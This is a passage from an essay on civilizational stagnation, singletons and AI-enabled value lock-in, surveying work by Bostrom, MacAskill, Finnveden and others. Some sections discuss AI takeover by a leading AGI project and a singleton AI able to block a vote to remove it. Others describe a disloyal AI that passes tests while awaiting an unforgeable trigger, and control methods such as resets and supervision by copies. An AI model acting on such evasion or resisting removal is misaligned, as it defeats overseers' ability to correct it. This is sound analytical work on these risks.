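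A true plateau is possible if people also lose knowledge. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people gradually lost complex tools, including all their bone tools. If a civilization with a steady population loses a fixed share of its knowledge each year while new ideas keep getting harder to find, its knowledge will settle at the level where losses cancel discoveries. Nobody has to enforce this plateau, but it would rise if the population grew or people kept better records. Jones leaves such losses out of his main model because modern methods of storing knowledge may remain effective.

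Jones also considers whether a society could save itself by encouraging people to have more children. More people produce more ideas, which benefit everyone, so parents who consider only their own families may have fewer children than is best for society. Population and income can both grow for ever if a government corrects this soon enough, but if it waits too long, even the best policy leads to an empty planet. In his calibration, it is too late once productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1 per cent a year. By then there is so much knowledge per person that the ideas of additional people are worth little, and a planner trying to maximize welfare would no longer choose enough births to prevent this outcome. People could still have more children, so the society is trapped only in the sense that it would never choose to escape.

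Some people might not follow the planner's reasoning, and a single group with many children could reverse the decline. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has exceeded seven births per woman in recent decades. A group of one million that grew by 2 per cent a year would reach eight billion in about 450 years. It would have to maintain its high birth rate as it grew and keep most of its children from leaving. MacAskill notes that it would also need a motive other than money, since the gains from extra research might take hundreds of years to arrive.

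### When AI does the research

Artificial intelligence software can be copied, so the number of minds doing research could grow even while the number of people fell. MacAskill notes that the growth models he finds most plausible predict accelerating growth if AI can replace human workers and its numbers can grow faster than the human population does now. Growth might still be slow if some essential task remained hard to automate.

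AI already speeds up its own development. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, inferred from this that AI coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. His inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

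A one-off doubling of research output would not prevent the stagnation that Jones describes. If the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, the doubling would make up for about 70 years of decline. In his simplest model, income would level off at about 7.4 times its starting level instead of 2.7 times. AI could remove this ceiling only if it could do research without depending on a shrinking human workforce, and could also run and replace the machines it needs. Population decline would then no longer explain why progress would stop.

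### Deciding to stop

Humanity might also choose to halt, or create institutions that have this effect without anyone intending it. Bostrom thinks this explanation has to meet four conditions:

- **Enough unwillingness:** opposition has to become strong enough to overcome the present momentum of research.
- **Worldwide enforcement:** no country or underground movement can be able to continue.
- **Permanence:** the policy has to survive for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
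- **A means that does not itself transform humanity:** if the halt depended on global mind control, for example, the result might already count as posthuman.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a United States law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. The sponsors want to stop only one technology, and permanently halting all progress would require much more than their bill.

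Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support the bill would receive when its sponsors announced it. It had not become law by early December. Even unanimous support would only show an unwillingness to develop one kind of technology, and research in other fields could continue.

The ban might still contribute to stagnation if the population is also shrinking. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any AI system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That would probably cover AI able to replace human researchers in general. A lasting worldwide ban of this kind would remove one way to escape Jones's Empty Planet.

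A national law cannot meet the second condition by itself, so the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against developing superintelligence anywhere. A later Congress could also repeal the ban. Even if the chance of repeal were only 1 per cent per decade, the law would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years.

The bill easily meets the fourth condition. It would rely on a new cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk, and on prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to the OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026). These are ordinary tools of government, but no government has used these or any other tools to keep a law in force for ten thousand years.

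Bostrom's conditions are therefore in tension. Surveillance and control of people's motives might make a halt worldwide and permanent, but they are also the measures most likely to transform human life. His fourth condition matters less if stagnation only means a halt below technological maturity, because a regime that stopped technological progress by controlling its subjects' minds would then be stagnant even if it counted as posthuman.

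### Growing slowly enough to last

People might restrain growth because they think fast growth cannot last. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) starts from the puzzle of why we see no aliens, even though a spacefaring civilization should have had enough time to spread through the galaxy. The puzzle assumes that such a civilization keeps growing exponentially or nearly so.

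Haqq-Misra and Baum doubt that any civilization can sustain exponential growth. The Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so the consumption of its resources cannot keep growing this way. At 2 per cent a year, consumption would be about 400 million times as high after a thousand years. Civilizations that grow exponentially must eventually slow down or collapse, as may have happened on Easter Island. Others may have grown slowly all along, like the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, and not had time to reach us. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) links the argument to research on the rapid growth of the world economy since the 1950s, which suggests that humanity's present course is also unsustainable.

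The absence of aliens is only weak evidence for this view. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) objects that if the limit keeps only some civilizations from colonizing other stars, the rest should still have spread. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves acknowledge that the limits to growth may lie beyond a single planet, and that sustained exponential growth may be possible even if nobody has achieved it.

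Even if population and consumption can grow only slowly, slow growth is not stagnation. People who argue for this limit think a slowly growing civilization could be technologically capable and even colonize space. Their argument has little bearing on how much people can learn.

A Happier World argues that a plateau at 1920s technology would not have lasted, because civilization would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. A permanent plateau would need technology that could run indefinitely on renewable supplies, so a civilization might have to keep inventing for some time before it could safely stop.

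### Why a plateau seems to need an enforcer

In a divided world, any one society can restart growth. Suppose there are fifty independent societies, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per century of starting to advance again. The chance that all fifty stay stagnant for ten thousand years is less than 1 per cent. If one authority decided for everyone, with the same chance per century of changing its mind, the stagnation would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long.

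MacAskill expects an unenforced stagnation to end because cultures change over many thousands of years, and eventually one of them restarts growth. He thinks AGI could lock in a society's values and prevent such change, but he argues that a civilization with AGI would not be stagnating. This assumes that whoever controlled AGI would use it for growth. A government might instead use it to watch for forbidden research and halt development well short of technological maturity.

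Extinction could also end a stagnation that nobody enforces. MacAskill points out that a stagnant period only adds to the total risk, because people who emerge from it must still face the dangers of whatever they invent next. If renewed growth were ten times as likely as extinction in every century, about 91 per cent of stagnant civilizations would eventually start advancing again, and the rest would die out.

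An enforcer would make stagnation last only as long as it kept both its power and its opposition to change. Long life alone would not guarantee this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson observes that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Permanent stagnation is therefore better understood as something a ruling order might impose than as a separate end state.

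## A single world authority, and whether it could be benevolent

To halt progress everywhere and keep it halted, a ruling order would need powers that no government has ever had. A singleton, an order with a single highest decision-making agency, might have them. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), that agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

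The definition leaves open who makes the decisions and how much they interfere in people's lives. In Bostrom's view, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but each party has a reason to act alone.

### Testing the definition

A democratic world republic could be a singleton. Its citizens might disagree about nearly everything and vote out the ruling party at every election, but they would settle the largest questions through one set of institutions that no province could defy. A dominant AI would also qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. It might enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on war, so discreetly that people hardly noticed it. Bostrom warns against picturing such an AI as a huge, rigid bureaucracy.

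A moral code could be a singleton without any government. Suppose the code tells its followers to trade only with one another. A merchant who joins gives up her trade with everyone else, so she gains only if followers could supply more than half of her income. Once the code had passed that point, every new member would make joining more attractive to the rest, and it could spread to everyone if people could detect cheating. But Bostrom also requires a singleton to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole world. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, humanity must behave roughly like a coherent agent. A universal code that only forbade theft would not be enough, because nobody could use it to divide territory or respond to a new danger.

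The United Nations has neither of the two powers. It cannot tax people or redraw borders, and any of five countries can veto Security Council action. Bostrom describes it and the League of Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government.

An empire whose parts are light-years apart would be a singleton only if its colonies could be relied on to pursue the same goals without supervision. If a colony 50 light-years away revolted, the capital would learn of it 50 years later, and a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would arrive 550 years after the revolt began. Bostrom says that even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. But he says a singleton could also form if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values.

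Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) raises an objection to the first power. No agency could prevent the heat death of the universe, after which nothing could process information. Nor could any agency stop a natural collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and might destroy everything in its path. If a singleton must be able to prevent every threat, there can probably be no singletons. The simplest fix is to count only threats that some agency could cause or prevent.

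### Will one form?

Bostrom's *singleton hypothesis* is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In 2005 he thought this was more likely than not. The hypothesis is a prediction, and he says singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a related belief among people who build AI. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry largely expects machines to replace humans as the driving force of society. In his account, people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He urged his listeners to reject that expectation.

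The word "eventually" in the singleton hypothesis makes it easier to satisfy. If a divided world has a small, constant chance of uniting in each century, and a singleton can never break up, a singleton is certain to form eventually. But humanity might first spread so far through space that nobody could ever unite it. If the chance per century were 2 per cent for unification and 1 per cent for irreversible dispersal, unification would come first in two cases out of three.

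Bostrom's first argument for the hypothesis is that political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and that countries have more recently formed regional alliances and international institutions. Wendt (2003), a scholar of international relations, goes further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*. He argues that individuals and groups struggle for recognition, and that without an authority above states this struggle leads towards a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Shannon (2005) replies in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project* that death is inevitable but very little else is beyond human free will.

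The trend is also less steady than it looks. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Ćirković (2008) counts no more than two dozen imperial powers in history, compared with countless city-states. He admits that arguments from human history are the weakest part of his case, but says they are just as weak when used to predict expansion.

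New technology could help or hinder a singleton. Bostrom expects better surveillance, reliable lie detection and faster communication to make central control easier, whereas cryptography could make it harder by hiding what people do.

### A decisive lead

A singleton could also form quickly, without anyone planning a world government. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suppose that the first project to build AGI also works out how to control it. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over how the AGI behaved. If the AGI soon helped build superintelligence, the project might be able to automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. The project alone would decide whether to share its power.

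Whether a single AI project could become a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much of it happens inside that project. Rivals who were only a little behind might catch up before the leader could use its advantage. Other countries might also act early, by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until the leader gave them copies of its AI. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could monitor it and take control.

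One partial precedent is the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world. But Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that much of what restrains people in this position would not restrain an AI. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI that valued every additional unit of resources equally would be indifferent to that bet, and would accept it if the odds improved even slightly.

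### The gains from unity

A singleton could prevent arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. It could also prevent a race to colonize space in which competitors burned up resources that everyone might have used for longer. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, summarizes the claim that a patient, well-coordinated civilization with no opponents might need no more than our present intelligence to eventually take over much of the accessible universe.

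Bostrom suggests that support for a singleton could grow as these problems became more pressing, especially after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both founded after world wars, though the League failed to prevent the second. But creating a singleton is also a coordination problem, arguably harder than those it would solve. Countries that do not trust one another enough to limit their weapons are unlikely to hand them all to a common authority.

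### Decay and distance

Even if a singleton formed, it might not last. Immanuel Kant feared that laws would lose their force as a government's territory grew, and that a world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. Ćirković thinks that overreach contributed to the fall of every historical empire. He credits the long survival of Chinese civilization and the Roman Catholic Church partly to their understanding of their own limits.

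These examples are only a rough guide, since every past empire had neighbours who could invade it or shelter its rebels, and a singleton would have none. It might also replace officials with software, which would remove some causes of decay, such as corruption and disputed successions. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could keep an institution's goals fixed for a very long time, but nobody has run a large institution for even ten thousand years.

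Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars, with a "city-state", which stays near home and makes the best use of what it has. His stronger argument is that expansion beyond a certain size makes a civilization less efficient, because signals take longer to arrive, carry limited information and pick up noise. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years each way, and one across the galaxy takes about 100,000.

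This counts against a singleton that governs a galaxy from one capital, but much less against one confined to a single planetary system. Light travels from the Sun to the Earth in about eight minutes, so a civilization that compact might be easier to unite than the world was before the telegraph. The singleton would have to stop its members from leaving to found independent colonies, or accept that its supremacy was only local.

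### Routes to a benevolent authority

Countries might create a world authority by treaty. According to Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, Kant is usually read as wanting a voluntary league of states and rejecting a world federation. She argues that he defended the league but kept the federation as an ideal. A voluntary league cannot be a singleton, because its members can leave. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a similar division among recent scholars, some of whom envision a formal world state while others prefer something much looser.

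In a federation, member states would keep control of local affairs but could not overrule the central authority on global ones. In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar suggest a coalition of democracies that would develop AGI together, with a fixed share of the votes for each country. If votes followed population instead, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed shares prevent this, but MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the shares could become badly unfair as real populations changed.

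A coalition of democracies would also leave out most of the world's people. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that this loses little moral diversity compared with autocracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This reasoning treats every tenfold increase as equally important, and the billions of people without a vote might reasonably use a different measure. They also argue, more practically, that the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and that a global democracy might itself turn authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

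An AI might instead govern on everyone's behalf. The writer Scott Alexander has described five ways of handing power to AI, which Parekh (2026) lists in *AI* as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". Under "God", people who were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit.

In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026), Jack Despain Zhou doubts that any AI could act for everyone. Zhou argues that even a single person is a coalition of competing wills, so humanity has no unified will for a machine to carry out. Any permanent settlement would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. Ordinary democracies also make decisions that some citizens hate, but the losers can hope to win later. Zhou's objection is therefore much stronger against a permanent authority than against government in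 general.

Any way of creating a single world authority could be dangerous, even if the authority itself would be good. Rousseau worried that creating a world government might do more harm than the government could ever make up for, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*. Zweibelson (2023) describes a "singleton paradox", in which an AI singleton might either end war permanently or start a catastrophic war between those who had one and those still trying to build one. MacAskill and Hadshar propose reducing this danger by giving outsiders a large share of the benefits and credible assurances that nobody would violate their sovereignty.

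### Staying good without rivals

Bostrom lists several outside pressures on badly governed countries: other states may overtake or invade them, their people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach them, and the example of happier societies may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these. A few people might also seize control of a good singleton from within, and nobody could then resist them.

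A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the missing pressures could matter. Suppose any good government, singleton or not, has a 1 per cent chance per century of turning bad. If outside pressure gives a bad government a 20 per cent chance per century of reforming, it will be bad about 5 per cent of the time in the long run. If a singleton has only a 0.1 per cent chance per century of reforming, it will be bad about 91 per cent of the time. The singleton does worse here only because its mistakes last longer.

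In this example the singleton never falls, so rule by a single authority is absorbing, but its benevolence is only metastable. A benevolent singleton would be a permanent end state only if its chance of going bad in each period shrank towards zero fast enough for the sum of those chances over all time to be finite.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies. People could then compare ways of living and move between them. This would help expose bad local policies, but it would not protect anyone from the singleton's own bad decisions, because it would control the borders between societies and could abolish the variety. Elections and independent courts have the same weakness if the singleton can override them. They would be more reliable if no single group controlled the means of enforcement, but a world where several groups could block one another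 might no longer have a single highest agency.

### A temporary authority

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) proposes a different aim, "viatopia", which is a stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He distrusts plans for a perfect society because later generations have usually found earlier utopias appalling. He would rather secure what would be useful for almost any good future, such as a low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war and the freedom to choose among many paths. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", a stable period in which people would be safe enough to work out what a flourishing society should be.

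Viatopia does not require a single world authority, but a temporary one could provide the safety it needs. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend that any AGI project likely to become a world government should start under explicitly interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a set number of years. Intelsat, which countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites, began this way. MacAskill and Hadshar expect people to design a better permanent system with more time to think and more capable AI to help them.

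In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes how a short arrangement could lead to a longer one. The country leading in AI might invite representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for a world with AGI. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then continue. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

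A series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the one before, is the benign counterpart of "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers use each period of power to secure a longer one. A reader, Jacob Watts, pointed out how similar the two are, and such a series could be a gradual slide into lock-in. Watts also noticed that power-hungry rulers want the same thing throughout, whereas people who are deliberating may change their minds about what they want.

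The longer a temporary authority lasts, the more likely it is to become permanent. Suppose it must renew its mandate every ten years, with a 2 per cent chance each time that the people in charge make their rule permanent. The chance of this happening is about 18 per cent over a century and 87 per cent over a thousand years. Finishing quickly would make the authority much safer, but rushing would defeat its purpose.

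MacAskill wants viatopia's structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, and he also wants to keep many futures possible. These aims are in tension, because an authority strong enough to protect the period of reflection against every challenger could probably also refuse to end it. A temporary benevolent singleton would need to remain good for less time than a permanent one, but it would also have to give up power.

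### Whether kindness is enough

In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo objects to rule by AI even if the AI is kind. She describes a future in which people live in comfort but no longer decide where their civilization is going. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also doubts that people could ever establish that the AI was benevolent. Better tests might resolve that doubt, but no test would answer her objection about self-government.

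Handing control to AI has serious support among people who work on AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community favours it, and says that the general public strongly opposes it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has denied supporting a handover. Williams is unconvinced, partly because of statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the denial consistent with Amodei's public record.

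Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that handing over control is a bad solution, but thinks the AI companies have no better one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that humans stay in charge by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. The only better alternative Mowshowitz knows of is to avoid building superintelligent AI.

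Giving people the right to dismiss the AI would answer Teslo only if they could really use it. The voters would then be the highest authority and the AI would work for them, so they would still govern themselves. But an AI that is itself a singleton can, by definition, prevent any threat to its supremacy, including a vote to remove it. It might promise to resign whenever people asked, and might keep that promise, but until it resigned they would be governing themselves only with its permission.

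## Whether a ruling institution could keep its goals for millions of years

People can rely on an AI's promise to resign only if the AI still has the same goals when they ask it to step down. A world constitution or a permanent ban on weapons has the same weakness, since each needs an institution that keeps its founders' goals.

### Why institutions have changed

Finnveden and colleagues describe several causes of past upheaval. Outsiders may invade, as Germany's enemies did when they ended Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich after twelve years. Outsiders can also unsettle a country just by arriving. The Japanese had almost given up guns, but they rearmed after an American fleet reached Japan in 1853. New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy. Rebels overthrow governments, often because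 soldiers join them or stand aside. Rulers also die, leaving power to heirs who may have different goals.

People disagree about how much the death of rulers matters. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2005), called succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that without ageing the average dictator would have held power for only four more years. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first, so a cure for ageing would not do much to prevent change unless its other causes were also removed.

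In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes that most of today's governments don't want to freeze society, because voters expect them to improve it. He suspects this motive might fade, since a very advanced society could have little left to improve.

### The argument in three steps

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who first made their case in 2022, assume AGI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It need not be superintelligent. They also assume that someone with ample resources wants stability and has time to develop suitable AI, so they don't claim that lock-in would be possible as soon as AGI arrives.

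The first step is to preserve a specification of the goals. Written rules do this poorly because they give little guidance on cases their writers never imagined. An institution with AGI could instead store a whole mind, such as a copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing hard cases with the founders. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

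The second step is to carry out the goals faithfully. AI workers have to learn about the world, and learning might change their own goals. The institution could therefore reset them often to a state it had thoroughly tested, give the same task to several of them, and have copies that had learned little supervise copies that had learned a lot. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a design while recently reset copies of the engineer approved each step.

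Testers could also put copies of the institution's AIs through simulated crises. But a disloyal AI might pass every test while waiting for a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. To guard against this, the institution would need to supervise its AIs whenever something unprecedented happened, or be able to read their intentions from their internal workings. Unlike today's AI companies, it could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow, expensive and no cleverer than people.

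The third step is to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It could spread its software and supplies around the world so no local disaster would destroy them all. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by blocking sunlight, and an AI civilization could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. Loyal AIs would do every essential job, so strikes and mutinies could not bring the institution down.

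A ruling institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with perhaps as much computing power as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for every person watched, but the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could probably manage with less surveillance, as long as it stopped others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival power or leaving to settle space without permission. The institution could still let people vote to change its policies.

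They consider the first and third steps solid. They are less sure of the second because they cannot rule out every source of drift, though they know of no credible objection to complete stability. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so by stagnating. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

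Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one. They allow that almost nobody might want an institution that its founders could never change. They also allow that stability might not take great effort, since values might settle by themselves if technology matured, people stopped ageing, and anyone could cheaply build AIs that pursued any goal equally well.

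### Eleven copies of a rule

Suppose an institution keeps eleven copies of its founding rule in different places. Each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of being corrupted, independently of the others. The institution compares all eleven once a year, accepts the majority version and repairs any copy that differs.

If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong each year, a single copy would probably be corrupt within 70 years. A group of eleven fails only if at least six copies go wrong in the same year. There are 462 ways to choose six copies out of eleven, and the chance that exactly those six fail is 0.01⁶ × 0.99⁵. Multiplying these, and adding the much smaller chances of seven or more failures, gives a chance of group failure of about 4.4 in ten billion per year, or roughly 0.04 per cent over a million years. Over a billion years, the chance rises to about 36 per cent, but 21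 copies would cut it to about 3 in 100 million.

Finnveden did a similar calculation for computer data in an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, after Trammell asked how much extra storage a billion years would require. He started with a petabyte, about eight million billion bits, and the error rate of ordinary computer memory. A bit stored once has a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving a billion years. If the computer stores each bit three times and corrects the copies by majority vote every day, the petabyte will still end up with more than a million errors. With five copies of each bit, there is a 99.99 per cent chance of no errors. Keeping the data at five sites, in case of earthquakes and accidents, brings the total to 25 times the original storage. Trammell wondered whether a civilization that used 96 per cent of its storage for backups could keep up with its competitors. Finnveden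 replied that it would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers.

These calculations assume that copies fail independently. Suppose a single cause, such as a faulty software update, also has a one in a million chance per year of ruining most of the copies together. That is more than 2,000 times the chance of six separate failures, and it would give the institution a 63 per cent chance of losing its rule within a million years. Extra copies would not help if the same update reached them too.

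Tampering is a worse threat than random errors, because an intruder can choose what to change. He could alter most of the copies of the institution's goals on the same day, or change the program that counts the copies' votes. Finnveden and colleagues say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, since one attack might do more damage where power is centralized.

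Even perfect copies of a rule may not settle what it means. Suppose the rule is "citizens decide by majority vote", and one citizen later makes a million digital copies of herself. Every record of the rule is identical, but none specifies whether she now has a million votes. The founders' stored minds could decide, but they would first have to learn how the world had changed, and their verdict might depend on the order in which they heard the arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking many copies of the founders, briefing each one differently and letting them debate. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe but inferior option and keep its AIs away from the question in future.

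The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a harder case in the same discussion. A civilization devoted to happiness finds a convincing argument for a more efficient way of producing it, but the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that all its AIs share, so copies voting on it would endorse the mistake. Finnveden answered that the civilization could be "unreasonably conservative" and forbid its AIs to do anything that looked like philosophy, though he thought this a bad idea. Dai doubted that philosophy and technology could be separated so cleanly. He also argued that if the only way to achieve lock-in wasted 99 per cent of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than whether lock-in was feasible. The loss should deter a thoughtful society, though a fanatical one might accept it.

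### Immortal rulers and designed heirs

A ruler might prefer to stay in charge personally. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Mortal rulers could preserve their goals by designing their successors. MacAskill expects that most new minds will be AIs whose preferences their makers can choose, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need secret police if every citizen had been designed to love the regime. Designed successors could also preserve values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation that designed its successors to agree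 with it could end that progress.

People might also make their own values permanent. A believer could make his faith immune to evidence, and communities might press their members to do the same as a sign of loyalty. Some changes would leave a person with no reason to reverse them, as when someone chooses to want to obey a certain teacher and to want to keep that desire.

Immortality is probably the weakest of these mechanisms. Robin Hanson notes on Overcoming Bias that people change their values within a single lifetime, and that bacteria, which biologists long thought immortal, compete fiercely. Design and self-modification act on values directly, but the same tools could also change those values. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, warns that because a computer's goals are much easier to edit than a brain's, AGI might speed up drift unless people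 worked hard to prevent it.

### Securing the next period of rule

An institution does not need to be very stable at the start if it reaches "lock-in escape velocity", meaning that its rulers use each period of secure power to secure a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the rulers could spread the investment over time, learn by experience how to build more reliable AI, and put off deciding exactly what to preserve. They might begin just to stay safe for the rest of their own lives, which would require much stronger institutions if AGI packed centuries of wars and inventions into a few years. Once they had built these institutions, making them last longer might take few extra resources.

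How long a regime could last depends on its risk of falling in each period. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later one is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 1 per cent chance of falling in every period. It would reach a million years in 17 periods, with an 84 per cent chance of surviving that long, and a trillion years in 37 periods, with a 69 per cent chance. But it would be certain to fall eventually, because the 1 per cent risk recurs forever. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, the risks would add up to only 2 per cent, and the regime would have about a 98 per cent chance of never falling. To have a chance of lasting forever, the regime must therefore keep reducing its risk per period as well as lengthening the periods.

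MacAskill thinks this process may already have begun. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the country leads the development of superintelligence and builds AI institutions on those values, the founders will have shaped the distant future. Tomasik finds it implausible that present-day values would be the ones to survive. Life on Earth has existed for billions of years, and it would be surprising if the humans of this century were the creatures whose values lasted for billions more. Even if he is right, some later and stranger set of values could still become permanent.

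### Rot and competition

Hanson is more sceptical in *Will World Government Rot?*, where he observes that software consistently rots even though it does not age. He explains that programmers keep altering a system to suit new needs and hardware, which ties together parts that used to be separate. Each change makes the next one harder, until people discard the system and write a new one. Legal codes become tangled in a similar way, and older firms tend to grow more slowly. Hanson leaves open whether a world government would decay in these ways or renew itself as whole industries and ecosystems do.

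An institution could reload its original software, but that software would no longer suit a changed world. If institutions decay because they adapt to change, the surest way to prevent decay is to stop the world from changing, which leads to stagnation.

Hanson also doubts that one power will take over, and if one did, he expects it to meet rival aliens in roughly a billion years. More recently, in *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admitted that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a world government that is good at its job and has bad values. His earlier fear was that a world government might rot or destroy civilization.

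Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, because he has not thought the idea through thoroughly. He thinks technology could largely eliminate ageing, generational change and natural disasters, and let governments see most of what their subjects do. He is less sure it could end competition between societies. Competition would end if one power gained an overwhelming lead, and it might end among several powers if they agreed to divide up space or could easily defend what they held.

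If competition continued, the future might still be predictable, because the hardest-working and most aggressive digital minds could come to fill most of the galaxy, whatever anyone had intended. Tomasik quotes Hanson's view that even if AIs' values were perfectly protected, the AIs would still gain and lose influence, so the mixture of values in power would drift. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a dominant institution, so their argument is much weaker for a divided world.

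### Minds that learn and copies that quarrel

A mind's goals would be fairly easy to protect if they were stored in a separate file, but human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. Tomasik expects that the goals of an AI made up of many interacting parts would be hard to isolate. Self-improvement makes the problem worse. Tomasik cites an argument by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about an AI that modifies itself a billion times without proving that each change is safe. If each change had a one in a billion chance of corrupting its goals, the AI would have only a 37 per cent chance of keeping them. Proving each change safe might solve this, but Tomasik doubts that anyone could prove much about the kind of AI people are now building.

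Responding to a similar point in the online discussion, Finnveden said he had mostly assumed that goals could not be separated, which is why he and his colleagues rely so heavily on resets, supervision and votes. These measures could catch a single AI that drifted, but they would be less likely to catch a change that also seemed reasonable to the supervisors.

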